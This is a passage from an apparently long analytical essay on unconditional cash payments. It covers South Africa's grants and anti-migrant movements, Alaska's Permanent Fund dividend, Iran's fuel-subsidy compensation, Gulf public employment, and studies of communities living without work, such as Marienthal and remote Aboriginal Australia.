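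Experiments elsewhere have had mixed results. In northern Uganda, the government gave young people in randomly chosen groups about $382 each to learn a trade and buy tools. Christopher Blattman, Nathan Fiala and Sebastian Martinez found that four years later these people earned 38% more than members of groups that received no grant, but were no less likely to protest or behave antisocially.

In Liberia, Blattman, Julian Jamison and Margaret Sheridan worked with 999 men in Monrovia who were at high risk of crime, many of them thieves or drug sellers. They randomly assigned the men to receive $200, eight weeks of group therapy, both or neither. Cash alone reduced crime at first, but the effect soon faded. Ten years later, theft and drug selling were still about half as common among men who had received therapy and then cash as among men who had received neither.

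Regular payments have done somewhat better. In the Philippines, where the government was fighting insurgents, officials chose at random which villages would get a monthly grant for poor families first. Benjamin Crost, Joseph Felter and Patrick Johnston found fewer violent incidents and less insurgent influence in those villages over the first nine months. Laura Chioda, João De Mello and Rodrigo Soares studied São Paulo after Brazil extended its family grant to 16- and 17-year-olds in 2008. They found that crime fell more around schools where more pupils became eligible. They thought extra household income or different friends were more likely causes than longer hours in class.

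Both of those programmes required families to meet conditions such as sending children to school, and neither paid unemployed men for being unemployed. The Philippine result also concerns armed rebellion, which South Africa does not have. A regular grant probably reduces some crime that people commit out of need. The evidence that it prevents riots or protests is weaker and comes mainly from comparisons without random assignment. Patricia Justino, for example, found that Indian states that spent more on social transfers in the late twentieth century had fewer riots, but those states may have been better governed in other ways.

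Taking money away may be more dangerous than never paying it. Jacopo Ponticelli and Hans-Joachim Voth studied unrest in Europe between 1919 and 2008 and found that riots and demonstrations became more frequent when governments cut spending. Protests also broke out in Iran when the government cut fuel subsidies in 2019. This is the best evidence from outside South Africa to support the view that the lapse of the SRD grant in April 2021 contributed to the unrest that July. It also suggests that a government will find it hard to stop paying unemployed adults once it starts, as Mboweni feared when he announced the grant.

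### Why people with grants still protest

South Africans began protesting often about local services in about 2004, as child support grants were reaching millions of families. This would be surprising if grants pacified people. Protesters sometimes block roads or burn buildings to demand taps, toilets and houses, but they seldom demand larger grants.

One reason may be that protest is more useful for getting taps and houses, which grants do not provide, than for getting grants. A national agency pays a grandmother's pension under fixed rules, and she cannot get it sooner or make it larger by blocking a road. Municipalities provide taps and houses, and councillors decide which street is next, so residents who burn tyres may bring the mayor to their street by the afternoon.

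Grants also leave most grievances unresolved. Sibusiso Zikode, president of the shack-dwellers' movement Abahlali baseMjondolo, told the Human Rights Commission that the movement had warned the government for years about the anger of the poor. He described settlements that had regular fires and no water, toilets or electricity. R2,400 a month feeds a family there, but it doesn't provide these services. Protests might still be more frequent or more violent without the grants, since there is no South Africa with the same unemployment and no grants to compare.

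South Africans of all races could claim the same grants under the same rules, but this had not made them feel that they belonged together either. During the riots, residents of Phoenix, a mostly Indian township near Durban, set up roadblocks against looters. The Commission found that racially motivated killings and assaults of black people took place at many of them.

### Which foreigners can claim

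The Commission recommended that all South Africans have a share in the economy, and called for "common ownership of the country's vast natural and other resources". This is close to Ferguson's idea of a rightful share, and it has the same difficulty of deciding who is entitled to one. The constitution promises social security to "everyone", but the rules for grants treat foreigners differently depending on their papers.

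| Legal status | Pension, disability and child grants | SRD grant |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, permanent residents and recognised refugees | Yes | Yes |
| Asylum seekers, and holders of special permits for Zimbabweans, Basotho and Angolans | No | Yes, since a court ruling in 2020 |
| People on other temporary visas, or without papers | No | No |

Courts did much of this. In 2004 the Constitutional Court extended the main grants to permanent residents, reasoning that they had made their homes in the country and paid taxes there. The 2022 census counted about 2.4 million immigrants, roughly 4% of the population, and only some of them are in the first two groups. HSRC researchers say there is no evidence that foreigners place an undue burden on the welfare system.

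### Attacks on migrants

Foreigners in poor areas have still faced repeated violence. In May 2008 mobs in Alexandra began attacking migrants, and the violence spread across the country, killing 62 people and driving more than 100,000 from their homes. About a third of the dead were South Africans, some of whom spoke minority languages that attackers took for foreign ones. Further waves killed at least seven people in 2015 and at least 12 in 2019. Jeppestown, where Fouksman did her interviews, was a centre of the violence in all three years.

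The anti-migrant group Operation Dudula began in Soweto in 2021. Its members became known for standing outside clinics and hospitals and turning away patients who could not show South African papers, until a court ordered them to stop in late 2025. They also campaigned against migrant children in schools. For such a campaign, a clinic makes more sense as a target than SASSA's offices, because SASSA checks every applicant's identity number and people without papers cannot draw a grant, while clinics treat anyone who comes. Clinics and schools already provide welfare on the basis of "presence", as Ferguson hoped a universal payment might, and the campaign against migrants has been most determined there.

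In 2026 a newer movement from Durban, March and March, set 30 June as a deadline for foreigners without papers to leave. Thousands of people marched that day, and the authorities deployed soldiers overnight in Johannesburg and Durban (allAfrica, *South Africa Protesters Confront Migrant Homes During Nationwide Marches*, 2026). Leaders sometimes lost control of the crowds, and there was some looting and arson (allAfrica, *Thousands March Against Illegal Immigration Across South Africa*, 2026). By then 25,000 foreigners had left (South China Morning Post, *Thousands protest in South Africa against immigration*, 2026).

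March and March's conduct in Durban suggests that it opposes more than illegal immigration, although it says that is its only target. Migrants camping beside a road there said the group had driven them from their homes and businesses. allAfrica's *Database of Victim Testimony Details Months of Violence By March and March* (2026) reports that the home affairs department had cleared all but three of 457 people at the camp in June. The group's supporters still converged on the camp in September for what they called a clean-up.

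### Does a citizens' share harden the border?

A payment that citizens receive as owners might unite them but also lead them to treat everyone else as trespassers. The best South African evidence is an analysis of a 2020 national survey by Steven Gordon of the HSRC. Interviewers asked when people who come to live in South Africa should get the same rights to grants and services as citizens.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
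|---|---|
| Never | 39% |
| Only after becoming citizens | 22% |
| After working and paying taxes | 12% |
| After living in the country for a year | 8% |
| Immediately | 12% |

At least 61% would therefore give immigrants equal rights only once they become citizens, or never. The law is more generous, since permanent residents and refugees can already receive grants. South Africans were also notably stricter than Europeans.

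Poor people were no more likely than others to want immigrants excluded, and neither employment nor education predicted the answer well. The strongest predictor was a belief that immigrants gain at South Africans' expense, by taking jobs, benefits or business opportunities. This finding is less informative than it looks, because people who already dislike foreigners will readily agree that they take jobs. People who trusted strangers were more willing to include immigrants, especially taxpaying immigrants, and so were people who supported one of the main parties. The link with party support is a bad sign for migrants, because nearly half of South Africans now say no party represents them.

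Gordon also found that people with more left-wing economic views were more opposed to including immigrants, the reverse of what one might expect in Europe. He suggests that the South African left has combined redistribution with nationalism, so its supporters want to share the country's wealth among the nation that was robbed of it. Some of the people Fouksman met reasoned this way. Nicholas, a 47-year-old who lived on short-term jobs, supported a grant for everyone who needed one because there was no work, but he also wanted the government to "chase away all the foreigners". Fouksman won over opponents of grants by describing the payment as every citizen's share of mineral wealth, so her success does not show that they would have accepted paying it to immigrants.

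This evidence fits the idea that a citizens' share would harden the border, but it doesn't show whether the payment itself would make people more hostile. Gordon's respondents may have wanted to exclude foreigners before they thought about grants. A better test would be a survey that told some people a payment was for every citizen and told others the same payment was for every resident, then asked both groups about their foreign neighbours.

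The evidence for solidarity among citizens is better. Runciman and colleagues found that 53% of people who earned R10,000 a month or more supported the SRD grant during the pandemic, compared with about 70% of people who earned under R1,000. Most of the better-off were willing to help pay for a grant they would never get. However, they were supporting a relief measure, and had not been told that citizens own the country together.

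### Are scarce jobs to blame?

Defenders of grants can reply that foreigners would face the same hostility without grants, because people are fighting over work. Residents of Jeppestown blamed the mobs of 2015 on migrants who worked for too little. The attacks of 2008 also came 12 years before the state paid any grant to unemployed adults.

Job scarcity explains the grievance, but not who attacks or when. Jobs have been scarce in South Africa since the 1970s, but the mobs have come in waves. The unemployed in Gordon's survey were also no more hostile than people with jobs. The migration researcher Jean Pierre Misago compared places after 2008 and found that violence broke out where local leaders organised it, often to gain power or get rid of business rivals, while equally poor places nearby stayed calm.

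In *Xenophobic tensions in SA point to governance failures*, Kaajal Ramjathan-Keogh and Sanjna Jain (2026) argue that South Africa has adequate laws but fails to prevent attacks or punish the attackers, who therefore expect to get away with it. The political scientist Mabutho Shangase (2026) takes the marchers' complaints more seriously. In *Testing the will of the people*, he treats the movements as a sign of deep grievances about immigration, public services and a state that does not answer to its citizens. The two accounts are compatible, since grievances may lead people to march and impunity may affect whether they then turn to violence.

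If so, a larger grant for citizens might reduce some of the anger over competition for jobs, since a man with a secure income has less to fear from a rival who will work for R30 a day. It would do little about the organisers or the police. Excluding migrants from the payment is unlikely to appease anyone, since people without papers already get no grant and March and March still wants them gone.

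## What happens where citizens are paid from oil wealth?

South Africa pays its grants from taxes, so taxpayers can always object that the money was theirs. Alaska, Iran and the Arab monarchies of the Gulf have paid people mainly from oil rent, which did not come out of anyone's wages. If Ferguson is right that people accept unearned income more readily as a share of common wealth, we should see this in these places. But among them, only Alaska's politicians describe the money as a share of common wealth. Iran's government offered cash to make up for higher fuel prices, and the Gulf monarchies give their citizens jobs.

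### How Alaska works out its dividend

Alaska received nearly $900 million when oil production on the North Slope was beginning, and legislators quickly spent it. In 1976 voters amended the constitution to save part of any future oil money. At least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and lease income now goes into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests in a wide range of assets. Nobody can spend the principal without another amendment. New oil money made up 12.2% of the fund's value in 1982 but 0.6% in 2016, so the dividend now comes almost entirely from investment returns.

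The Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) sets out the legal formula in three steps:

1. Add up the fund's net income over the past five years and take 21% of it.
2. Put half of that into a separate dividend account.
3. Divide the account by the number of people who qualify.

Suppose the fund earned $4 billion in each of five years. The formula takes 21% of the $20 billion total, or $4.2 billion, and residents share half of that. If 630,000 people qualify, each gets about $3,300. Since 21% of five years' income is roughly one average year's income, residents get about half of what the fund earns in a typical year.

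Legislators first planned to pay Alaskans $50 for each year they had lived in the state since statehood in 1959. The United States Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that this treated newcomers unequally, and the state sent everyone the same $1,000 that year. Anyone who has lived in Alaska for a full calendar year can now claim the payment, including children, refugees and foreigners with permanent residence. The main exception is people who spent the year in prison for a serious crime.

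### Why Alaskans think the money is theirs

Alaskans have an unusually good case for calling themselves owners of their state's oil. *The Alaska Dividend Program* (2010) explains that the state took title to about 24% of its land when it joined the union, including the land under the oil wells. Before then, outsiders had taken most of the profit from Alaska's natural resources. Governor Wally Hickel called Alaska an "Owner State". According to *Children and Alaska's Permanent Fund Dividend*, Jay Hammond, the governor who did most to create the dividend, also supported it because he believed individuals would spend the returns better than government programmes would.

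When Alaska Watchman (2026) asked that year's candidates for governor about the state's oil dividend, Jessica Faircloth, an independent, described it as the way to share resource wealth "with the people who own it". Treg Taylor, a Republican, called it a promise.

*Executive Summary of Findings from a Survey of Alaska Voters* (Harstad, 2017) reports a telephone survey of 1,004 voters. Sixty-four per cent said they would rather pay higher state income taxes than lose the dividend to fund public services, up from 29% in 1984, according to the Omidyar Network. Support grew as people got used to the payment. However, the question was hypothetical because Alaska had abolished its income tax in 1980. The survey's sponsor, the Economic Security Project, promoted cash payments, and Omidyar helped to fund it.

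### Work in Alaska

Alaska's dividend is the best test of how a lasting payment to everyone affects work, because it has run for so long. Its effect on work is hard to measure because there are no Alaskans without a dividend to compare with. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Jones and Marinescu (2022) compared Alaska with a mix of other American states, weighted to resemble Alaska before 1982 in employment, industries, ages and schooling, and looked at how the two diverged. To see how large a gap chance could produce, they repeated the calculation for states that had no dividend.

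Researchers found that the payments had no effect on the share of people with a job, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. Some of those people may have cut their hours, while others may have taken a small job after having none. The data cannot separate the two groups.

Earlier research on lottery winners implied that the dividend should have reduced employment by 1.7 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu think spending made up the difference, because residents spent their dividends in local shops and restaurants, which then hired more people. Using other studies, they estimate that this hiring would add about 1 point to employment. A study by Robert Feinberg and Daniel Kuehn, which compared Alaskans with one another, found that the dividend reduced hours of work. Both results can be true, since a comparison within Alaska misses the jobs that everyone's spending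 creates.

The comparison with other states also has a weakness. *Control VAR* (2025) points out that Alaska may have followed its own path while North Slope production rose and fell, one that no mix of other states would reproduce. The payment is also modest. *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (2026) puts it, in 2026 dollars, between about $1,040 in 1984 and $3,800 in 2022, which is useful for a family of four, but hardly anyone could live on it. The findings therefore agree with the South African ones on small grants, but do not show what a payment large enough to live on would do.

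### Dividends or public services?

Alaska's legislature followed the dividend formula for 34 years. Then oil prices collapsed, and so did the tax revenue that paid for schools and police. In May 2016 legislators set aside $1.362 billion for dividends, but Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it, and each resident got $1,022. One serving and two former legislators sued, including Clem Tillion, who had fought for the fund in the 1970s (KTOO, *How Alaska decided to give its oil wealth to everyone*, 2017). They argued that the formula entitled residents to the money without a yearly vote. The court ruled that the dividend is not guaranteed, because the constitution lets the legislature and the governor decide each year how to spend the fund's income.

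In 2018 Alaska's legislature also began to use the fund's income for general government spending. A yearly withdrawal, set as a percentage of the fund's average value, now provides more than 66% of the state's general revenue, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska’s Largest Renewable Financial Resource*. Since 2018 the legislature has had to divide the same money between dividends and public services.

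Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend of $1,000 cost the state $685 million (Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025)). The state spends more than that on only two departments, education ($1.4 billion) and health ($1.1 billion). For 2026, Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed paying the full formula amount of $3,650 (Alaska Governor's Office's *FY 2027 Budget at a Glance*). With as many recipients as in 2025, that would cost about $2.5 billion, as much as both departments together. His budget would have taken $1.5 billion from savings, and Senator Bert Stedman said the governor's approach would leave the state "completely broke" (KTOO's *Dunleavy’s proposed budget requires $1.5B from savings* (2025)).

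Legislators settled on much less. The 2026 payment was $1,200, including a $200 "energy relief payment" (Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division, *2026 PFD Amount*, 2026). The extra $200 came from higher oil revenue after the war between the United States and Iran raised prices (KSTK, 2026). The 2025 dividend of $1,000 had been the smallest ever after inflation (KMXT, *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000*, 2025). Without the energy relief payment, the 2026 dividend was also $1,000, so it was worth even less. Since 2020 legislators have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years, which suggests they expect voters to notice.

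Walker, who ran for governor again in 2026, wanted to make a single payment of $10,000 and then end the dividend (Stone 2026, *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program*). That is ten years of dividends at the 2025 level, but less than three years at the formula amount. Walker and Hoffbeck, in *A PFD proposal, not a mandate*, stress that the fund would remain and that the change would need broad public support.

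The strongest argument for dividends is that cutting them takes a larger share of income from poor families than from rich ones. Keithley (2026), in *Who pays for increased school spending*, calculates that raising $342.6 million for Alaska's schools by cutting dividends would cost a household of four $2,200. A family living on $40,000 would lose 5.5% of its income, and a family on $400,000 about 0.5%. An income tax could raise the same sum mostly from higher-income families. But cutting a payment that legislators vote on every year is much easier than bringing back a tax that Alaskans have not paid since 1980.

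### Cash for cheap fuel in Iran

Iran's government used to share its oil wealth by selling petrol, gas, electricity and bread far below cost. This helped rich households most, because they owned the cars and the large heated homes. On 19 December 2010 the government raised all these prices at once and quadrupled the price of rationed petrol. In return it began to pay 455,000 rials a month, then about $45, for every member of nearly every household. There was little protest. Officials had put the first payment into people's bank accounts weeks earlier but blocked withdrawals until the new prices took effect, so families could see the money before they had to pay more.

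Iran's payments came to about 29% of the median household's income, roughly twice the SRD grant's share of median income per head in South Africa. The economists Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei (2018) followed the same households before and after the payments began. Overall, they found no fall in hours of work or in the share of people working or looking for work. Women and self-employed men worked slightly more, perhaps because they put some of the money into small businesses. People in their twenties may have worked a little less, and some of them may have been studying instead.

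No other study covers so large a payment to so many people, but this one is an imperfect test of a generous basic income. Fuel and bread prices rose on the same day, so most families gained much less than 29%. The study also covers the early period, when people could not know whether the payments would last.

Iran's payments to citizens continued but lost most of their value. They cost more than the higher fuel prices brought in, and the government had no reliable way to cover the difference. Inflation rose above 30% a year, partly because of international sanctions, while the payment stayed at 455,000 rials. By late 2019 it was worth about $4 on the open market and bought roughly a fifth of what it had in 2010.

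On 15 November 2019 Iran's government raised petrol prices again, this time without warning, by 50% for a monthly ration and by 200% beyond it. It promised to pass the proceeds on to about 60 million people and began paying within days, but protests had already spread to around a hundred cities. Security forces shot into crowds and the government cut off the internet. Amnesty International documented more than 300 deaths, and Reuters reported about 1,500, citing Iranian officials.

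Iranians were much poorer in 2019 than in 2010 and had seen the earlier compensation shrink, so comparing the two years does not show that paying first keeps the peace. A government that lets one such payment shrink will find it harder to persuade people to accept another.

In 2022 Iran's government raised the payment to between 3 and 4 million rials a month for everyone but the richest tenth, to compensate for higher food prices. At the end of 2025 the currency collapsed and protests spread across the country again. In January 2026 the government offered nearly everyone 10 million rials a month in credit for basic goods, worth about $7. The protests continued, and security forces killed thousands of people.

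### A state job in the Gulf

Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Bahrain and Oman give citizens free schooling, free health care and cheap energy, and often help them with housing. But families receive their share of the oil money mainly through state salaries. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on people who live without ordinary jobs, reports that in 2001 most of these states employed more than 60% of their national workforce, and the UAE employed 90%. The share has since fallen in Saudi Arabia, but in Kuwait the state still employs more than four in five working citizens.

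These jobs satisfy the work norm, at least formally. Many are real jobs in schools, hospitals and ministries, while others exist mainly to pay someone a salary. Chan and colleagues conclude that such employment can sustain high wellbeing but raises people's reservation wage, the lowest pay for which they would take a job. A graduate who expects a government post with short hours and a good pension has little reason to work in a shop and may prefer to wait years for the post.

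Private firms hire foreigners instead. Qatar's legal minimum wage is 1,000 riyals a month, about $275, plus food and housing, and a citizen in a government office earns many times as much. Migrants usually need an employer's sponsorship to stay in the country, which weakens their bargaining power and keeps their wages low. This makes citizens more expensive to hire by comparison, so the migrant system and the public jobs reinforce each other.

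Governments have tried to move citizens into private work. Kuwait adds a monthly supplement to the wages of citizens who take private jobs. In 2011 Saudi Arabia began to punish firms that employed too few Saudis. Jennifer Peck (2017) estimated that the policy put 63,000 more Saudis into private jobs within 16 months, but that about 11,000 firms closed and total private employment fell by 418,000. Later efforts have gone better. The number of Saudis in private firms rose from about 1.7 million in 2020 to 2.4 million in 2025, partly because many more women were working.

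Migrants do much of the work in these economies but have no share in the oil wealth. They make up close to nine in ten residents of Qatar and the UAE, and more than two-thirds in Kuwait. Few can ever become citizens, however long they stay. Between 2024 and mid-2025, Kuwait also withdrew citizenship from more than 37,000 people, most of them women who had acquired it by marrying Kuwaitis. Officials said they were correcting fraud and legal errors, but the withdrawals also reduce the number of people with a claim on the state.

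This is stronger evidence than any South African survey that a valuable citizens' share can make a country less open to foreigners. Alaska pays its dividend to permanently settled foreigners with little controversy, but the dividend is small, and the federal government, not the state, decides who may enter the country.

### Does oil money buy obedience?

Political scientists have long described the Gulf arrangement as a bargain in which rulers provide income and citizens leave politics to them. It belongs to a broader theory of the rentier state, which lives mainly on rent from abroad instead of taxing its own people. The Iranian economist Hossein Mahdavy set out the idea in 1970, and Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani extended it to the Arab world in the 1980s. A government that needs taxes has to bargain with the people who pay them, and may have to give them a parliament in return. A government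 with oil can avoid taxing its people, buy support with jobs and benefits, and pay for a large police force. The theory would apply equally to a state that lived on the profits of AI companies.

In 2001 Michael Ross used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 to compare oil exporters with other countries. He found that countries that depended on oil exports were less democratic than similar countries without oil, both in the Middle East and elsewhere.

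Gulf rulers act as if giving citizens money prevents unrest. As uprisings spread through the Arab world in early 2011, Kuwait's emir gave every citizen 1,000 dinars, about $3,600, and free basic foods for over a year. Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending, including 60,000 new security jobs. Bahrain's king promised every family 1,000 Bahraini dinars, but mass protests began three days later. Many of the protesters belonged to the Shia majority, who complained that the state kept them out of the army and police. Saudi and Emirati forces then entered the country to help the government restore control.

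Kuwaitis have not been quiet either. Although the state employed most of them, they had an elected parliament that could question and remove ministers, and protesters stormed the parliament building in November 2011. The emir suspended parliament in 2024. Iran, where the theory began, had a revolution in 1979, only a few years after its oil income soared.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) objected to the way Ross and others compared countries. Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, and was not a democracy before anyone found oil there. They instead compared each country with its own past, using data going back to 1800 for some, and found that growing oil and mineral wealth did not generally make governments more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that foreign companies had kept most of the profits until governments took over their oil industries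 in the 1970s, and found that oil did make a move to democracy less likely after that. Oil probably does more to keep existing autocrats in power than to turn democracies into autocracies.

Economists have had a similar argument about whether resource wealth slows growth. In 1995 Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner reported that countries which relied on exporting raw materials had grown more slowly than others, a pattern often called the resource curse. Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte later pointed out that measuring reliance on these exports confuses cause and effect, since a country whose factories fail will depend on raw materials even if it has few of them. Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik found that resources slowed growth only where institutions were weak. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, saves its oil income in a fund and has kept its taxes high.

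### Which payment has lasted best?

| | Ground for the payment | At the start | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | Ownership | $1,000 a year in 1982 | $1,200 a year, worth about a third as much after inflation |
| Iran | Compensation | 455,000 rials a month in 2010, about $45 | 10 million rials a month in shopping credit, about $7 (January) |
| Gulf states | A job | Salaries that grew with the oil boom of the 1970s | Salaries still well above private pay for most citizens |

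Of the cash payments, Alaska's has lasted best, with a dividend every year for 45 years. However, residents have lost control of the amount. Describing them as owners of the oil wealth makes abolishing the dividend very unpopular, but it doesn't establish how much they should get. Once legislators abandoned the formula, they could shrink the dividend every year without ending it.

Compensation has held up least well as a reason for paying citizens. It made sense to Iranians in 2010 because they could compare the payment with the new price of petrol. But it was for a particular loss at a particular time, and within a few years neither the payment nor the petrol price had the same real value. Each later price rise needed a new payment.

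Of the ways to pay citizens from oil wealth, public salaries have kept their value best, probably because public employees expect regular raises and can make trouble for a government that refuses them. Citizens who receive salaries have also felt reassured that they earn their money. But the Gulf states that pay these salaries have far more oil per citizen than Iran or Alaska, so their wealth may explain why salaries have kept their value better than the form of payment does. Saudi Arabia, which has many more citizens to employ than Qatar, is already moving its citizens towards jobs in private firms.

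South Africa could not fund any of these systems from its minerals alone. The people Fouksman interviewed in Jeppestown liked the idea of a share of the mines. But mineral royalties have brought in only roughly R15 billion to R30 billion a year in the 2020s. That is between R20 and R40 a month for each resident, or at most about a tenth of the SRD grant. Mining companies also pay ordinary company tax, but the state already spends that money on services and existing grants.

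## What becomes of communities where work has gone but income continues?

Most Alaskans who collect the dividend live in households that also earn wages, so Alaska cannot show how people live when a payment is nearly all they have. Some smaller communities have come closer to that situation. The people of Marienthal, an Austrian mill village, lived on unemployment relief after their factory closed. Many Aboriginal people in remote Australia have depended on state payments since the 1970s. The Eastern Cherokee of North Carolina have shared out casino profits since the 1990s, although the casino also brought them jobs.

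### Marienthal after the factory

Marienthal is a village about 20 miles southeast of Vienna. Its 1,486 people had depended on one textile factory, which the owners shut in stages between July 1929 and February 1930 and then began to demolish. Late in 1931 a team from Vienna came to study how long unemployment had affected the village. In *Marienthal*, first published in 1933, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel explain that they wanted both statistics and close acquaintance with the villagers.

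The Marienthal researchers decided that nobody on the team would merely observe. They handed out about 200 pieces of clothing, ran free medical consultations and taught a course in pattern design, which got them into people's homes. They opened a file on each of the 478 households, asked 80 people to write down how they had spent a day, and had about 40 families record their meals for a week. They also went through the records of the library, the clubs and the shops.

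Three-quarters of the families lived on unemployment payments, which came to about a quarter of normal wages. After 20 to 30 weeks, a lower emergency payment replaced this insurance benefit, and it ended after another 22 to 52 weeks. Anyone who did paid work lost the money. Officials cut off a man who earned a little by playing the mouth organ, and a woman who delivered milk and took some home for her children. One family of seven spent 88% of its relief on food. On the day before the fortnightly payment, 19 of 38 schoolchildren brought dry bread or nothing for lunch, compared with two on the day after.

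People had more free time than ever, but they used it to do less:

| What the team counted | Change | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Books borrowed from the workers' library | −49% | 1929–31 |
| Subscriptions to the Social Democrats' main newspaper | −60% | 1927–30 |
| Members of the Social Democratic Party | −33% | 1927–31 |
| Members of the German nationalist glee club | −62% | 1927–31 |
| Members of the cremation society | +19% | 1927–31 |

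Cost does not explain the drop in reading, because the library had abolished its fee and unemployed people could buy the newspaper very cheaply. Some club members had left the village, especially those in the glee club, who had mostly been office staff at the factory. Most of the clubs that kept or gained members saved people money. The cremation society, for example, covered the cost of a funeral.

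The sociologist Christian Fleck notes in an introduction to the book that many political activists at the time expected mass unemployment to end in revolt. In Marienthal the Social Democrats won 80% of the vote in 1929 and 79% in 1932. Villagers had often come to blows after party meetings, but in the 1932 campaign they only tore down a few posters. However, complaints to the authorities about neighbours supposedly working while on relief rose from nine in 1928–29 to 28 in 1930–31, of which 21 were unfounded.

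The team watched from behind a window as 100 people walked down the main street. Two-thirds of the men stopped at least twice, compared with about one in six women. Most of the men had stopped carrying watches. A 33-year-old man listed his morning activities as waking his sons, fetching wood and going out to the field, then wrote, "In the meantime midday comes around." The women had lost their factory jobs too, but they still had to cook, clean and mend clothes the family could not replace. Many still wanted to go back to the factory, and not only for the wages.

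Jahoda and colleagues judged that 70% of families were resigned, meaning they kept the home and children in order but expected nothing. Another 23% were "unbroken" and still made plans, and 7% were despairing or apathetic. These attitudes followed income closely. Unbroken families had an average of 34 schillings a month for each adult or the equivalent in children, resigned families 30, despairing families 25 and apathetic families 19.

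Lazarsfeld later conceded that the team had probably never sampled people well and had sorted them into types by intuition. The most energetic young people may also have emigrated before the study began. More importantly, the villagers had lost their work and most of their money at the same time, and the relief rules punished them for trying to do anything useful for pay. Their apathy is therefore weak evidence of how people with a secure and adequate income would respond to losing work.

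### What a job gives besides money

Lazarsfeld put much of the blame on idleness. In a 1971 foreword, he compared Austria's dole with the American public works of the 1930s, which left the unemployed poor but gave them tasks. Jahoda had reached a similar view by late 1933, when she went back to the village. She opposed Austria's new authoritarian government but supported its work scheme, because she thought only work of some kind could counter the resignation.

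In the 1980s Marie Jahoda proposed that a job gives people five things besides money, which they may not notice until they lose them. These are a timetable for the day, contact with people outside the family, a part in some shared purpose, social status, and a reason to be active. Jahoda thought that people needed all five to stay mentally healthy, and that hobbies or volunteering could seldom supply enough of them. The psychologist David Fryer objected that lack of money caused most of the harm, because people who cannot pay next month's rent cannot plan their lives.

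*Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) pooled the results of earlier studies to test the theory. Employed people scored higher than unemployed people on all five benefits and on income. Each of these six factors was linked to better mental health when the others were held constant, so Jahoda and Fryer were both partly right. Together the six explained 19% of the differences in mental health between people. These are correlations, and depression may itself cause people to lose their jobs or see fewer friends.

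They found that retired people lacked Jahoda's five benefits almost as much as unemployed people did, though retired people were less short of money. This is a problem for Jahoda's theory because most retired people are content with their lives. Losing a timetable and colleagues therefore cannot by itself explain why unemployment makes people miserable.

Ninety years after the first study, Austria's employment service offered a job to everyone in the same municipality who had been out of work for at least nine months. The scheme ran from October 2020 to March 2024. Kasy and Lehner (2025) evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, randomly choosing which of the first 62 participants would start four months early and comparing them with those still waiting. Everyone who was offered a job after the preparatory training accepted it. Those in work had more income, more structured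 days, more social contact, and a stronger sense of purpose and recognition, but their physical health hardly changed. Long-term unemployment in the municipality almost disappeared, and other residents did not lose jobs as a result.

Participants were paid more than people on benefits, so this experiment cannot separate the effects of the job from those of the money. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues separated them in the Rohingya refugee camps of Bangladesh, where refugees could not legally take ordinary jobs. For two months they gave some people simple paid work and others a similar amount of cash without work. The workers' wellbeing improved much more, and about two-thirds of them said they would work another week without pay. Two months of work in a camp is very different from a permanent job, but this is the clearest evidence that work can help people in ways that the same money does not.

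### The quarrel over sit-down money

Aboriginal Australians coined the phrase "sit-down money" for unemployment benefit. The benefit reached remote communities in the 1970s, soon after many people there had lost their work. Cattle stations had employed Aboriginal stockmen for rations and very low wages, and many owners dismissed them when a tribunal ruled that they must receive equal pay from the end of 1968.

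Some community leaders worried about the effects of unemployment benefits, and in 1977 the government offered an alternative, the Community Development Employment Projects scheme. A community that joined gave up individual benefits and received a grant of about the same total value, with extra for equipment. Its council chose part-time work, such as building houses, collecting rubbish or looking after land, and paid members to do it. By the early 2000s more than 35,000 people were taking part.

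Noel Pearson, an Aboriginal lawyer from Cape York in far north Queensland, attacked the welfare system in *Our Right to Take Responsibility* (2000). He argued that people had to give something to get something in both the old hunting economy and the wage economy. Welfare required nothing in return, and over time, he said, people stopped expecting anything of themselves or their children. He thought welfare had also corrupted the duty to share with relatives. He had watched drinkers use that duty to demand money for alcohol from grandmothers who were trying to buy food. Ferguson, by contrast, sees the right to demand a share as a model for a just income.

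Pearson wanted conditions on benefits. From 2008, in four Cape York communities, a commission that included local elders could call in people whose children missed school, or who broke the law or their tenancy agreement. It could put part of their benefit on a card that worked only for essentials. School attendance rose in Aurukun, the largest of the four, but the government also spent heavily on services there, so it is hard to say how much the conditions achieved.

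Alcohol complicates Pearson's case. The anthropologist Peter Sutton, who had known Aurukun since the 1970s, described how violence and suicide increased after a beer canteen opened there in 1985. Welfare money paid for the drinking, but it had been arriving for years before the canteen opened, which suggests that the canteen caused much of the harm.

In 1979 and 1980 the economist and anthropologist Jon Altman lived with a small group of Kuninjku people in Arnhem Land, on Australia's north coast. Valuing wild food at shop prices, he found that hunting, fishing and gathering provided nearly two-thirds of their income. Welfare paid for flour, ammunition and fuel, and sales of bark paintings and other art added a little. Altman called this a hybrid economy and argued that people in it were working hard, though officials recorded them as unemployed.

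Altman defended the community work scheme because it could support a life of hunting, art and caring for land. Its rules were flexible enough for local organisations to count these activities as work, and participants could earn extra money without losing their pay, whereas the man with the mouth organ lost his benefit for doing so. Altman came to describe the scheme as close to a basic income.

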